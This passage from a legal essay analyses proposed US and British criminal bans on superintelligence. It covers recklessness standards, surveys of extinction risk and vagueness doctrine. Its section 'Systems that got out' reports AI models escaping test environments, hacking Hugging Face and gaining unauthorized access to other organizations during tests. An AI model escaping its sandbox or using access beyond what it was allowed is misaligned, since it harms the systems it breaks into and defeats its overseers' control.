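It would also help to require specific evidence, to distinguish disasters that someone can merely imagine from those whose steps scientists can describe and partly test. The British draft has a similar requirement for precautions. Before imposing them, the Secretary of State (the cabinet minister responsible) must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that describes how AI development could produce a dangerous capability, how each precaution would reduce the risk, and the evidence or reasoning behind it. The Secretary of State must also review the assessment at least every six months. If ministers had to meet a comparable requirement before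 adding a new accelerant to the list, researchers would at least know what harm their work was thought to risk.

Supporters can also limit how long a ban lasts. Casar has moved in this direction since the midterm elections. Reason reports that he now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that would stay in place until people have better control of the situation. British supporters also have a domestic model. Hansard records that Lord Hunt, in the Lords debate, praised the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos in the 1980s, when nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than two days. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and embryo research in Britain continued under it. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, doubted that anything similar would work for superintelligence because he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

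A temporary ban needs someone to decide when it ends. If it lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, a few determined skeptics could keep it in force indefinitely, and a few optimists employed by AI companies could claim that scientists already agree. Parliament could avoid both problems by making the ban expire after, say, five years unless members voted to renew it.

A life sentence is hard to reconcile with a ban that might end in five years. If researchers found a safe method and Parliament lifted the ban, the student could still be in prison for experiments that her former classmates were now free to run. Parliament could release her, but a maximum sentence of a few years would have avoided most of the problem.

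## How great a risk the criminal law requires, and whether AI development meets it

Recklessness is the natural charge against a developer who hopes there will be no catastrophe. Supporters of the bills think anyone racing to build a superintelligence is plainly risking other people's lives. Opponents answer that nobody knows how large the risk is, so nobody could prove it to a jury. The two sides disagree partly about the risk from AI and partly about how large a risk must be before the law may punish someone for taking it.

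### What a reckless person has to know

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Congress never adopted the Code, but federal judges often borrow this definition. They would probably use it here too if the American bill punishes reckless violations, as Tom's Guide reported.

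English law also requires the defendant to be aware of the risk. The leading case is *R v G* (2003), a different case from the terrorism appeal of the same name. e-lawresources' *R v G & R [2003] 3 WLR House of Lords* recounts that two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and threw them under a trash bin. They assumed the fire would burn itself out, but it spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. At the time, under *R v Caldwell* (1981), people could be reckless if they gave no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the boys' convictions. Since then, a defendant must have been aware of the risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances he knew about. Lord Bingham thought that stupidity or lack of imagination should not expose anyone to conviction for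 a serious crime. The High Court of Australia later noted that he also rejected the suggestion that people who ought to be convicted would now go free.

Clause 8(1) of the British draft brings back part of the old rule, because it also covers a developer who merely "failed to give due consideration" to the risk. It is fairer than *Caldwell* in one respect. It compares the developer with a reasonable person who has the same knowledge, expertise and resources, so a court would not judge an 11-year-old as if he were an adult.

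Under the Model Penal Code, failing to notice the risk would be at most negligence, and only if the failure was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Clause 8(1) does not require a gross deviation. Supporters could point out that in England gross negligence manslaughter carries a maximum of life imprisonment and does not require awareness of the risk. But the prosecutor has to prove that somebody died, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the negligence was exceptionally bad. The draft would allow the same sentence without proof of any of these.

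### How likely is "substantial"?

No statute gives the required risk as a percentage. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Commonwealth Criminal Code* is a practitioners' guide to a law that took its idea of recklessness from the American Code. It suggests that the drafters chose "substantial risk" for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning", but it is clear that the harm need not be more likely than not. Judges in the state of Victoria used to require that likelihood, but dropped the requirement when they had to deal with Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers gives about a 17 percent chance of death.

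On one reading, a risk is substantial only if its probability exceeds some fixed level, however grave the harm. The Code's wording gives this reading some support, because it requires a risk to be both substantial and unjustifiable, and "substantial" would add little if every unjustifiable risk were substantial. A fixed level also protects people from prosecution over remote possibilities.

On the other reading, the required probability falls as the harm gets worse. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan provide the theory behind this reading in *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter of their 2009 book on criminal law. They argue that people are culpable when they show insufficient concern for others by imposing a risk that their reasons do not justify. A surgeon may take a large risk to save a patient, while a prankster may not take even a small one for a laugh. On this account, the size of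 the risk matters only when a court weighs it against the reasons for taking it, so "substantial" is not a separate requirement.

Some courts do not require the harm to be likely. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a ski-lift operator at Vail skied down the mountain too fast to control himself and killed another skier. The lower courts had dismissed the case because a death was unlikely. The Supreme Court of Colorado sent him to trial, holding that whether a risk is substantial depends on both the likelihood and the magnitude of the harm. English law is looser, because the test in *R v G* does not contain the word "substantial". In a later appeal, published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal did not accept a defendant's argument that the prosecution had to show he had foreseen "an obvious and significant risk".

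The table applies both readings to three chances of catastrophe. The fixed level of 5 percent is invented, since no court has chosen one.

| Chance of catastrophe | Same odds as guessing | Fixed level of 5 percent | Level that falls with gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | One digit | Substantial | Substantial |
| 1 percent | Two digits in a row | Not substantial | Substantial |
| 0.01 percent | A four-digit PIN at the first try | Not substantial | Probably substantial |

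A court that set the level at 15 percent would exclude all three and still convict the man playing Russian roulette. On the other reading, even a 0.01 percent risk of killing everyone alive probably counts, because it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. That reading still needs a lower limit. Colin Howard's textbook, which the Australian guide cites, excludes a "bare logical possibility" even where the conduct has no social value.

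A court would probably prefer the second reading, with some such limit, because the alternative has absurd results. A man who plants a bomb with a 1 percent chance of destroying a city, merely out of curiosity, is reckless by any ordinary standard. The chief executive's case is harder because he says he has several good reasons for what he does.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

To explain "unjustifiable", the Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who is justified in performing an operation he knows will very likely kill the patient, because he reasonably thinks she has no safer chance. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes their advice that, in less obvious cases, the jury should weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew. After that, the drafters admitted, any attempt to state the final test "beg[s]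 the question", and the jury has to decide whether to condemn the defendant's conduct.

For the chief executive, a jury would have to decide whether curing diseases or staying ahead of China justifies a chance of killing everyone. Experts can only inform that judgment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which most of the national security experts who responded put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. AI researchers are more divided. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a large survey of them, says that 34 percent would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 percent if it developed more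 slowly, and 29 percent if it kept its current pace.

That split would help the chief executive argue that he did not grossly deviate from reasonable conduct. It would not settle the matter, since a whole industry can be careless. His defence would also be unusual. According to the Australian guide, there is no known reported case in which a defendant defeated a charge of recklessness by showing that the risk was justified, probably because prosecutors rarely charge people whose risks might have been justified.

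Clause 7(3) of the British draft does not apply to a charge of recklessness, so a defendant could argue that a reasonable person would have gone ahead because the benefits were worth the risk.

### What the surveys measure

The prosecution's best-known evidence would be the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 by AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10 percent) and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before the results were published.

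The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this English wording from the 2023 round. The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

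A defense lawyer would first object that researchers who worry about extinction may have been more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts partly answers this in its methods *FAQ*, which says that in 2023 almost everyone who answered any question also answered one mentioning extinction. Less worried researchers were therefore not skipping those questions, though they may still have been less likely to take the survey at all. Selection can certainly matter. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent. The sample may also be biased the other way, because AI Impacts thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less.

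*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that wording can also greatly change the results of expert surveys. Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3 percent named existential risk. These results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and worry more about fake news, but a jury that heard only one of them would be misled.

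A second figure of 10 percent measures something different. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if there were no further safeguards. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A very bad computer worm could cause losses that large without any superintelligence. The experts also all work on AI's harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out the method, says participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

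Prosecutors might also offer the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or the governments that supported it, so a court couldn't treat it as a joint expert opinion on how likely a catastrophe is. It would be more useful for showing what a developer could have known, because the court must consider under clause 8(4) how foreseeable the risk was from the information available to him.

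### Systems that got out

A jury might give more attention to incidents that have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know at the time what the models were doing, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. MeriTalk (2026) lists the breach among the incidents that Sanders's office cited in support of the American bill. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company.

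These incidents are good evidence that leading companies can lose control of a system before they release it. They weaken any argument by the chief executive that his model was harmless until somebody deployed it. They would also matter under clause 8(4), which directs the court to any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk", so a company that changed nothing after July 2026 would need a good explanation.

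A system that breaks into a company is still far from one that can neutralize the police and the armed forces, which is roughly how the draft defines ASI. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something. According to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic's models seem to have reached the internet because the company and its testing partner misunderstood each other, rather than by deliberately escaping. A defense lawyer would call that an ordinary mistake, but a prosecutor could answer that a much more capable system might get out through the same kind of mistake.

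### From the whole field to one training run

The AI Impacts survey asked about all future advances in AI, by anyone, with no time limit, but the chief executive is on trial for one training run.

Suppose the world's companies carry out 200 very large runs, each with the same independent chance of causing the catastrophe. For the total risk to be 10 percent, each run's chance would have to be about 0.05 percent, or one in 1,900. That is well below any fixed level a court is likely to choose, though it might be enough on the other reading. But the assumption of equal chances is unrealistic, because most runs probably carry almost no risk of extinction and a few later ones may carry nearly all of it.

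Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, seems to think the danger comes mainly from future models. In Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, he describes the risk from present models as low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. A prosecutor who called him as a witness would get both statements. To convict an AI company's chief executive of recklessly risking human extinction, the prosecutor would have to show that the executive's training run was one of the dangerous ones. The best evidence would come from the company's files, such as forecasts of the new model's abilities, test results from the previous model, and emails from engineers who wanted to wait.

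In practice the prosecutor might never have to prove this, because the British offense requires only a substantial risk of developing or facilitating ASI. The chief executive's run may be quite unlikely to produce a superintelligence, but if anyone ever builds one, the run will almost certainly have brought it somewhat closer. The requirement that the risk be substantial therefore does little to limit a charge of facilitation. The American offense may be even easier to prove. If recklessness there means ignoring a risk of breaking the ban, the prosecutor would only need to show that the defendant knew his model might have a forbidden trait, such as the ability to deceive people.

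The probability of catastrophe would then matter mainly in deciding what a reasonable person would have done. Both offenses are therefore weaker versions of recklessness than their supporters' rhetoric suggests. Someone convicted of gambling with humanity's future should at least have taken a sizable risk, but neither bill would require the prosecutor to prove that he did.

### What public warnings prove

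In most trials for recklessness, it is hard to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk, because nobody can observe what he was thinking. The Australian guide gives the example of a driver who lights a cigarette while filling his car with gasoline. The danger is obvious, but unless he was suicidal, he presumably didn't think of it, so he was negligent at most.

Several senior figures at AI companies have publicly warned of the dangers of AI, so they would find it hard to claim at trial that they had never considered them. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for the world to make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority, according to NDTV. More recently, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" if the pace of progress went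 unmanaged. He is quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, an article about an open letter signed by more than 1,250 AI researchers.

Private remarks could be even more damaging. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives choose their words in public to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him. He does not name the executives there, so his statement proves nothing about any particular one. But a witness who had heard a defendant express such fear could testify to it.

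Someone who signed a warning about AI in general may sincerely believe that his own company's next model is safe. He may even have started the company because he thought others would be less careful. A jury could disbelieve him, but it would need more evidence than a general warning that he knew about the risk from his own training run. Some people also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt, and an executive who claimed in his defense that he had exaggerated would have to tell the court that he had misled the public.

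Relying on public warnings would also punish candor, because an executive who warned everybody would be easier to convict than a rival who took the same risk and said nothing. Company lawyers would advise silence, and the public would lose a useful source of information. This is the best argument for the phrase "failed to give due consideration" in clause 8(1), which removes the advantage of staying silent. But the phrase is too broad, because it also covers people who never thought of the risk. Parliament could reach the silent rival more narrowly by punishing people who suspect a serious risk and deliberately avoid finding out.

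### When experts disagree

Researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). IBTimes Australia reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", a remark the defense would quote at trial.

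Some skeptics doubt that there is a real risk to estimate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, says that making a working virus takes the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that the process fails if any part is wrong. Others, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, have long doubted that language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

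Other researchers share these doubts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 52.4 percent said that AI as capable as a well-trained person would need a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, a larger training run using today's methods could not produce a superintelligence. But 30.4 percent of those polled thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8 percent thought it not plausible at all.

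In a criminal trial, the jury must be sure of guilt. In *R v Cannings* (2004), the Court of Appeal quashed a mother's convictions for murdering two of her babies after experts had disagreed about the cause of the deaths. The court said that it will often be unsafe to proceed when a case depends almost entirely on a serious disagreement between reputable experts. A year later, in *R v Kai-Whitewind*, it refused to make it a rule that any such disagreement defeats the prosecution. Juries may prefer one expert to another if they have good reason.

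Those cases concerned a past event, the alleged killing of babies, and a real possibility that the babies had died naturally meant that the mother had to go free. Whether someone took a risk is a different question. Two hunters see something move behind a bush, and one says it is a deer while the other says it is a man. A third hunter who hears them both and fires is reckless, even if it was a deer. The disagreement made shooting risky, so it doesn't raise a reasonable doubt about whether he took a risk. The Australian guide supports this approach, because under it a risk is judged as a reasonable observer would have seen it at the time, and facts that came to light later are no excuse.

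The chief executive therefore can't defend himself just by calling a skeptic as a witness. A reasonable person who knew that half of the researchers surveyed put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more would not have treated it as zero. But the researchers' disagreement is better evidence that there was a risk than of how large it was. If the law required a probability of at least 10 percent in every case, the jury would have to be sure that the true figure was that high, even though 49 percent of the researchers had put it lower, and expert disagreement would probably defeat the prosecution. If the law requires a lower probability for graver harms, the jury need only be sure that the risk was more than negligible and that the chief executive's reasons did not justify taking it.

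### The chief executive, the engineer and the student

Suppose the chief executive's safety team told him in writing that his run had a 1 percent chance of producing a system nobody could control, and he read the memo and started the run. Under *R v G* and on the second reading of the Code, he knowingly took a risk that a jury could easily find unjustified. If "substantial" means at least 5 percent, he would be acquitted under the Code. Without the memo, the prosecutor would have his public statements, the surveys and the incidents, which together prove that he knew the field was dangerous but leave real doubt about whether he knew this run was. Under the British draft, he could be convicted with or without the memo if the jury thought a reasonable chief executive would have waited.

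The engineer has never thought about superintelligence, so she is not reckless under *R v G* or the Code. Clause 8(1) removes that defense, and the presumption about precursor skills makes the risk easier to prove. A prosecutor could add that, since July 2026, anyone working on the hacking abilities of AI models should have thought about what happens when one gets out. She would answer that a reasonable security engineer would have thought about it and carried on. She could cite the Hugging Face attack herself to show that defenders need models like hers. Information Age reports that when the company tried to analyze the attack, the safety restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hindered it, and it had to use a freely available Chinese model to contain the intruders. A jury would probably acquit her, but a prosecutor could avoid the argument by charging her with intentional development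 instead, because the benefits of her work are no defense to that charge.

The student may know more about the danger than the engineer. Suppose she has read the surveys, signed an open letter and written a blog post saying that automated AI research could end in human extinction. This would show that she knew the field posed a risk, but not that the few small models on her laptop did. On any reading that excludes bare logical possibilities, a charge of recklessness against her should fail. The prosecutor could then use only clause 14, which does not require proof that she created any risk.

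## Whether a US court would find the offense too vague

To decide whether the chief executive recklessly tried to build a superintelligence, a jury would need to know what one is. In the United States, his lawyers could ask a judge to dismiss the charge before trial by arguing that the law is "void for vagueness", meaning that it does not define what it prohibits clearly enough. For federal laws, judges base this doctrine on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away anyone's liberty without "due process of law".

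### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

In the 1920s, Oklahoma required contractors on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", and those who paid less risked jail. But employers paid different wages for the same work, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). It held that a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would disagree about how to apply it.

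Courts accept criminal laws that require some guessing. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen were charged under the antitrust laws, which made unreasonable restraints of trade a crime without listing them. Justice Holmes rejected their vagueness objection, writing that a man's fate often depends on his correctly estimating "some matter of degree". In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on deliberate noise that disturbed classes at a nearby school. The justices said they could never expect "mathematical certainty from our language", and people could get a good idea of what would disturb the school from its normal activities.

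The doctrine also keeps officials from deciding for themselves what the law forbids. A Jacksonville ordinance let the police arrest "habitual loafers", "common night walkers" and people who wandered about without a lawful purpose. They used it against two white women and two Black men who were driving to a nightclub together. The Court struck it down in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972). In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification on request. The law let each officer decide what was credible, and the police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years. The Court said in *Kolender* that preventing arbitrary enforcement was the more important of the doctrine's two concerns.

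Arbitrary enforcement is a serious worry with AI because so few companies develop frontier models. If nobody can say which models are superintelligent, a prosecutor could charge a company whose chief executive had quarreled with the president and ignore a rival with an equally capable model.

### How strict the test is

Judges demand more clarity from some laws than from others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop near Chicago challenged an ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court upheld the ordinance and set out what affects the strictness of the test:

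- Economic regulation can be less precise, because businesses can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means.
- Civil penalties allow more imprecision than criminal ones.
- A requirement that the defendant knew what he was doing can reduce vagueness, especially the problem of fair notice.
- A law that threatens constitutional rights, such as free speech, has to be clearer.

These factors conflict when applied to the American bill. Large AI companies employ many lawyers and could ask the new federal department questions. But few business regulations carry a possible 20-year prison sentence, and lawyers can give only limited help if the text is unclear. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the bill, calls the definition "a nightmare" for a general counsel who has to tell engineers what they may legally train. The bill's mental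 element is also fairly weak. Reason, which quotes the introduced text, reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. That supports the earlier press account and means that the government would not always have to prove that a developer knew his system was illegal.

Developers would probably argue that the bill restricts speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government could reply that running thousands of chips for three months doesn't exchange ideas, and that people can't understand the billions of numbers in a trained model by reading them. That reply seems right about training, but it would be weak if prosecutors used the law against someone for publishing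 a paper.

### Changing definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors have described their target in several ways. When they announced the bill on September 3, 2026, its full text was not yet public, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including any that someone could easily modify to do so. But a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Only the summary covers a system that equals human performance without exceeding it.

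When they introduced the bill on September 23, the sponsors had settled on AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to the release republished by the Orlando Advocate. The introduced text seems to follow this later version. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The extra words "or tasks" could matter, because there are far more tasks than domains and many tasks are easy for a computer.

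An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, also defines artificial superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in 2025 to create a federal program for testing advanced AI. According to a summary on the legislation website Congress Docket, a superintelligence must be able to operate by itself for long periods, outperform people across domains and potentially modify itself to get around human control.

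The table compares the four versions. The last column assumes that "human" means a typical adult, which none of these accounts specifies.

| Version | Level of ability | Breadth | Another way to qualify | Could it cover today's best models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds people | A broad range of domains or tasks | Able to disempower humanity | Probably |
| Release, September 23 | Exceeds people | Most domains | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Possibly |
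| Introduced bill, as described by Stan | Exceeds people | Most domains or tasks | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Possibly, and more easily than under the release |
| S. 2938, as described by Congress Docket | Exceeds people | "Across domains" | None | Less likely, because it must also meet the other two conditions |

Today's leading models translate, write computer programs and answer exam questions at least as well as most adults. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that they match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the September 3 wording might have banned products that millions of people use. Replacing "match" with "exceeds" and "a broad range" with "most" makes this argument much harder.

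Ganglani goes further and claims that no model on the market meets the bill's definition, since even the best ones fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that beats people at 60 tasks out of 100 might still fail at some that an intern finds very easy. Whether a model beats people at "most" tasks also depends on how the list is divided, since mathematics could count as one domain or as three (algebra, geometry and statistics). The choice of human matters even more, because a model might outperform a typical adult in most academic subjects but do worse than a specialist in nearly all of them.

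These difficulties resemble those in *Connally*, where the employer did not know which wage the law meant or how large an area it covered. Congress could remove some of the difficulties here by specifying a comparison with, for example, a professional in each field. Without that, two honest experts could get the same scores from the same tests of a model and still disagree about whether its makers had committed the offense.

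The other way to qualify is to be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is easier to understand but harder to test. The July attack on Hugging Face was worrying, but it did not come close to showing that AI agents could overthrow a government, and no responsible laboratory would run an experiment that could settle the question.

A loose definition of superintelligence is less of a problem in S. 2938, because the bill uses it mainly to set what the Department of Energy studies. An error might lead officials to study a borderline system unnecessarily, but it would not send anyone to prison. The bill's fines, of at least $1 million a day, are for deploying an advanced AI system without cooperating with the testing program, and the bill normally identifies those systems by the amount of computation used to train them.

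### Real facts and imagined cases

Three recent Supreme Court decisions give opponents of the bill their most promising argument. The first, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), concerned a law that set a minimum sentence of 15 years for anyone who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. The law counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury.

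To apply this last part, known as the residual clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the offender's earlier crime and estimate how dangerous it was, without considering what he had actually done. One of Samuel Johnson's convictions was for possessing a sawed-off shotgun, so judges had to decide whether the ordinary owner of such a gun keeps it in a closet or takes it to a robbery. Justice Scalia asked whether they were supposed to find out from a survey, Google or gut instinct. Judges also didn't know how much risk was enough, and the Court held that the two uncertainties together made the clause too vague.

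But the Court did not condemn every law about risk. Scalia distinguished applying an imprecise standard to real-world facts from applying it to "a judge-imagined abstraction". Dozens of criminal laws use phrases like "substantial risk", and he did not doubt that they were generally valid when a jury applied them to what someone had actually done.

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended *Johnson* to deportation. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines, after two burglary convictions. The statute covered crimes that by their nature involve a substantial risk that the offender will use force. Judges again had to imagine an ordinary burglary, and the Court again found the law too vague. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), which concerned longer sentences for using a gun in certain crimes, the government asked the Court to save the statute by letting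 juries consider how the defendant had actually committed his crime. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted that this would avoid the vagueness problem but concluded that the words of the statute did not allow it.

If a company has finished a model that prosecutors call a superintelligence, experts can test it, though they may disagree about what counts as "most domains". If agents raid the company halfway through training, the jury has to imagine the finished model, estimate its abilities and compare them with those of an unspecified human. An opponent could say that this repeats the problem in *Johnson* and makes it worse, because nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, whereas judges imagining an ordinary burglary could draw on thousands of real ones.

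The government has a good answer, which is that the judges in *Johnson* had to ignore the defendant's own conduct, whereas here the jury would see the company's code, hardware, test results and emails. Predicting where real conduct was heading is normal in criminal trials. When the police arrest a man with a half-built bomb, the jury has to imagine the finished one, and nobody thinks the law against bombs is vague for that reason. On this view, *Johnson* requires real conduct but not a finished product, and every AI prosecution would involve real conduct.

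The comparison with the bomb is only partly convincing, though. Jurors know what bombs do, and an expert can say with confidence whether these chemicals and that timer would explode. Experts examining an unfinished model could be unsure what it would have been able to do and whether those abilities would have made it a superintelligence. Those are close to the two kinds of uncertainty that made the law in *Johnson* too vague, even though the evidence here is real.

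The distinction between existing and future systems therefore probably doesn't decide the matter, because the charge also matters. If prosecutors allege that a developer tried to build a superintelligence, the jury has to decide what he meant to build, which is a fact about the past, and needn't predict whether he would have succeeded. If they allege that he recklessly risked building one, his plans are not enough, and the jury has to judge what his model might have become. The argument from *Johnson* is strongest against the recklessness charge.

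### A list with a catch-all

The precursor ban resembles the law in *Johnson* because it combines a general phrase ("could lead to" superintelligence) with a list of six traits. *Reason* reports that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill also mentions "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

If the six traits are only examples, the phrase "could lead to" would be a catch-all, and a vaguer one than the residual clause. That clause at least required a "serious potential risk", whereas almost any useful ability could lead to superintelligence. If the list is complete, the phrase is much less of a problem, because prosecutors would have to prove one of the six traits. Roll Call says the prohibited characteristics "would include" certain abilities, which leaves both readings open.

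A court that wanted to save the ban could treat the list as complete, or strike the catch-all and keep the rest. When the Supreme Court struck down the residual clause, it left the four listed crimes in place. It took a similar approach in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the appeal of Enron's former chief executive. The statute made it a crime to deprive people of "honest services", which could mean almost anything, so the Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks, which decades of earlier cases had mostly been about. There are no earlier cases on superintelligence to show a judge what the core of this offense is, so the judge would have to rely on the list.

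The listed traits are also ambiguous. Ganglani points out that recursive self-improvement, which Casar calls a target of the bill, is a matter of degree. Engineers have long used programs that automatically search for the best settings for training a model, which Ganglani calls a weak form of self-improvement. Such a program does part of the work of AI research, and it is unclear whether that is enough to "automate" it.

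"Greatly accelerate" is no more exact. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by the AI testing organization METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Most people would call a doubling great, but the figure describes a whole company's progress, while the bill concerns the capacity of a particular system. Prosecutors could not determine from even an exact measurement of that progress which model had violated the law.

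Reason warns that the bill would criminalize today's AI, while Ganglani thinks no existing model meets the definition of superintelligence. They are mostly discussing different parts of the bill, since a model can fall well short of superintelligence and still have a precursor trait. In their September 23 release, the sponsors said that AI models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, so the release is quite strong evidence that the sponsors meant to include some current systems.

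That is awkward for them politically, but it could help them in court. A ban on all dogs would be unpopular, but every dog owner would know it applied to them. If the bill plainly covers today's leading models, the main complaint is that it bans too much, and the vagueness doctrine does not protect people from laws that are clear but too broad.

### The law on designer drugs

Congress has already criminalized dealing in things that had not been invented when it passed the law. In the 1980s, chemists could avoid the drug laws by slightly altering a banned molecule, because the government listed illegal drugs one by one. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 closed this gap. It treats a substance meant for human consumption as illegal if the substance meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug, and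 it must have a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. Selling an analogue can carry up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under the American AI bill.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a seller must know to be convicted under the Analogue Act. Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders taken as stimulants, and had compared them to cocaine and crystal meth in recorded phone calls. The Court held that prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that he knew the substance was illegal, even if he did not know what it was. Alternatively, they could show that he knew what it was and what made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague under a looser standard, and the Court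 replied that a knowledge requirement reduces that problem.

Congress could add similar requirements to the AI bill. A developer would be guilty only if he knew that his model was illegal or that it had the abilities that made it illegal. This would protect an engineer who did not know what her model could do. It would also make internal test results the most important evidence at trial, much as the phone calls were in McFadden's case.

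However, a developer can know the facts about his model without knowing whether the law covers it. Suppose he knows that it beats most people on 60 of the 100 tests his company uses. He still can't tell whether it exceeds humans in "most domains". Requiring proof that he knew he was breaking the law would protect him, but it would also acquit an executive who had sincerely persuaded himself that the law did not cover his system. A knowledge requirement also does little to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because prosecutors would still decide which tests to count.

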